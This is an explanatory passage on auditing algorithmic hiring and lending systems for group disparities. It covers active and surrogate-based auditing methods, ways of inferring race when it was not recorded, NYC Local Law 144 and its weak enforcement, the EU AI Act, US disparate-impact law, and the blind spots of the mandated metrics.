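Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, reduce the number of queries by using what the auditor already knows about the model. The auditor starts with a set of possible models, such as all linear classifiers, and is assumed to know how applicants' features are distributed in each group. That is enough to calculate the approval gap for any candidate model. The audit then proceeds as follows:

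1. Keep every candidate that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Calculate the largest and smallest approval gaps among these candidates.
3. If the two differ by at most 2ε, report the midpoint, which is within ε of the true gap.
4. Otherwise, query a case on which the remaining candidates disagree, and return to step 1.

The best query is the one that leaves the least work after the less helpful answer. If V is the set of remaining candidates, the number of queries needed in the worst case is

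Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V after the answer y to query x),

or zero once the gaps are close enough.

Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain income, and that the cut-off is one of 100 values. Each query about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range eliminates about half the possible cut-offs, so seven queries are enough to find the right one. The auditor can then calculate the gap in approval rates between two groups from their income distributions.

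The saving depends on the true model being in the starting set. If the auditor made the same assumption about the invented lender and gave every test applicant a northern postcode, the model would approve all of them. The auditor would conclude that the cut-off was at the bottom of the range and the gap was zero, when the gap is 20 points.

If the assumption holds, the estimate remains accurate even if the firm later switches to another candidate model that would have given the same answers to the auditor's queries. A random sample doesn't guarantee this. Yan and Zhang show that this guarantee can require more queries than estimating only the current model's gap. Finding the best query is computationally intractable in general, so they offer a faster randomised algorithm with comparable guarantees.

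Nobody can list all the candidates for a large language model, so *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses small surrogate models in a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). The method measures the difference in AUC between two groups. For a toxicity detector, AUC is the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

BAFA starts by querying the audited model on a small sample of texts. It then trains two surrogate models to reproduce the audited model's scores on those texts to within a tolerance. BAFA also trains one surrogate to maximize the AUC gap over the whole dataset and the other to minimize it, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the gap. It next queries the audited model on the texts where the surrogates disagree most, retrains both surrogates, and repeats until the bounds are close together.

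Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two datasets of about 50,000 texts each. For Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, they built a hate speech detector with a deliberately large AUC gap of about 0.14. For Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, they had GPT-4.1-mini infer people's occupations and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target.

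| Dataset | Target error | BAFA | Stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Civil Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, 41-fold, came from the model with the planted bias. On the biographies, BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The true gaps there were 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could have met the looser target by guessing zero without making any queries.

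The researchers could tell when the error reached the target because they knew the true gap, which a real auditor would have to estimate from the bounds. On Civil Comments, the bounds contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but they were less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the bounds as a guarantee in such cases. The method also needs true labels and group membership for the texts, and repeatedly retraining the surrogates takes a lot of computing time.

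### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Many firms don't know their applicants' race, and American lenders generally may not ask for it on a credit card application. Auditors often infer it from surnames and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on both:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) · P(area | group).

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 1,000 members of A but 1 in every 1,000 members of B. The odds that the applicant belongs to A are then 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

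The auditor's estimate depends on how they use these probabilities. Suppose the invented lender doesn't record applicants' groups, but the auditor knows that 60% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones belong to A. An auditor who assigns each person to the likelier group will put every northerner in A and every southerner in B, and find a gap of 100 points. An auditor who instead counts each northerner as 0.6 of a person in A and 0.4 in B, and each southerner as the reverse, will estimate rates of 60% and 40%, which are correct.

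The weighted method works here because the lender treats both groups alike within each area. A second lender refuses everyone in the south and approves only members of A in the north, so its approval rates are 60% for A and zero for B. The weights split its 60 approved applicants into 36 for A and 24 for B, giving an estimated gap of 12 points instead of 60. In general, if D is 1 for an approval, G is 1 for a member of A, and Z is the area,

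estimated gap = true gap − E[Cov(D, G | Z)] / [P(G = 1) P(G = 0)].

The covariance measures how strongly approval is associated with group membership within an area, so the method understates the disparity most when a lender favours members of A over their neighbours in B.

An auditor can calculate bounds on the gap without assuming anything about how the lender treats the groups within each area. The north has 100 applicants, 60 from A and 40 from B, and the second lender approved 60 of the 100. At least 20 of those approved belong to A, because B has only 40 applicants there, and all 60 might. The gap is therefore between −20 and 60 points, so the auditor can't tell which group the lender favours. For the invented lender, the bounds coincide at 20 points because everyone in an area gets the same decision.

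Often the attribute is missing only for some people. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits of hiring tools published under New York City's Local Law 144, and 83% of them reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers supposed that all x applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If a tool selected s of that group's n known applicants, its true selection rate is between

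s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and some of another 50 people whose sex is unknown. The women's recorded rate is 0.9 times the men's. If the men's rate is held fixed, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. This range can be too narrow, because some of the unknown applicants may be men, which would change the men's rate too. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, and those 20 were men and the other 30 women, the ratio would be 0.59.

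Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could fall below four-fifths if all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which they consider unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could.

### What the law requires

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

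For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, it reports the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. In both cases, the audit also gives each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule.

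The law sets no minimum ratio and, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), doesn't require an employer to act on a disparity that the audit finds.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. It doesn't prescribe a metric. Providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, although regulators can demand documentation and datasets. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for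 hiring and credit systems.

American federal law on disparate impact affects how useful a measured gap is in court, though it doesn't require firms to commission audits. The Justice Department says that under the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion, an employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. Every claimant would have to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes. To help identify one, an auditor would need to test other models, which would usually require the employer's data.

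Private claims and claims under state law remain possible, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Justice Department's opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works; Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises their essay. Crowell & Moring expects the opinion's arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate-impact liability.

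Federal policy may also make data on race and sex scarcer. The EEOC has voted to publish a proposal that would end mandatory employer reports on workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from one of those reports.

### How employers have complied in New York

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites Groves and colleagues, who counted 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, which contained the 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Of the 25 reports they identified from 2023, only 13 were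 followed by another in 2024.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that is ignoring the law from one whose tool isn't covered because recruiters give it little weight. Wright and colleagues, who had found 13 reports in an earlier search, called this "null compliance".

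The published audits often reveal little about the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and to use "test data" if there isn't enough real data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores give every group a similar rate, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

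Over half the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. These findings can both be true because each report in their sample contained about 30 ratios, so many reports can include a low ratio even when few ratios are low. In the later study, 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires.

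The city did little to check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained funding and staff and enforced more aggressively in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

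### What the mandated metrics miss

An audit that compares how many men and women score above the median can miss a disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

Pooling can also hide discrimination. If one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, the pooled ratio is 1, although each employer's ratio is 0.67.

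The required statistics cover only race and sex, so they would miss discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list demographic inclusiveness among the problems they encountered while building software for these audits.

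Like any comparison of selection rates, the audits also don't account for qualifications and miss biases that cancel out. If outsiders could submit applications to the tool, they could detect some of those biases by changing only the applicant's name.

The metrics would detect a gap like the invented lender's. An employer whose tool followed the same postcode rule would find an impact ratio of 0.67 for group B. The employer could comply with the law by publishing that ratio and notifying candidates, and could keep using the tool.
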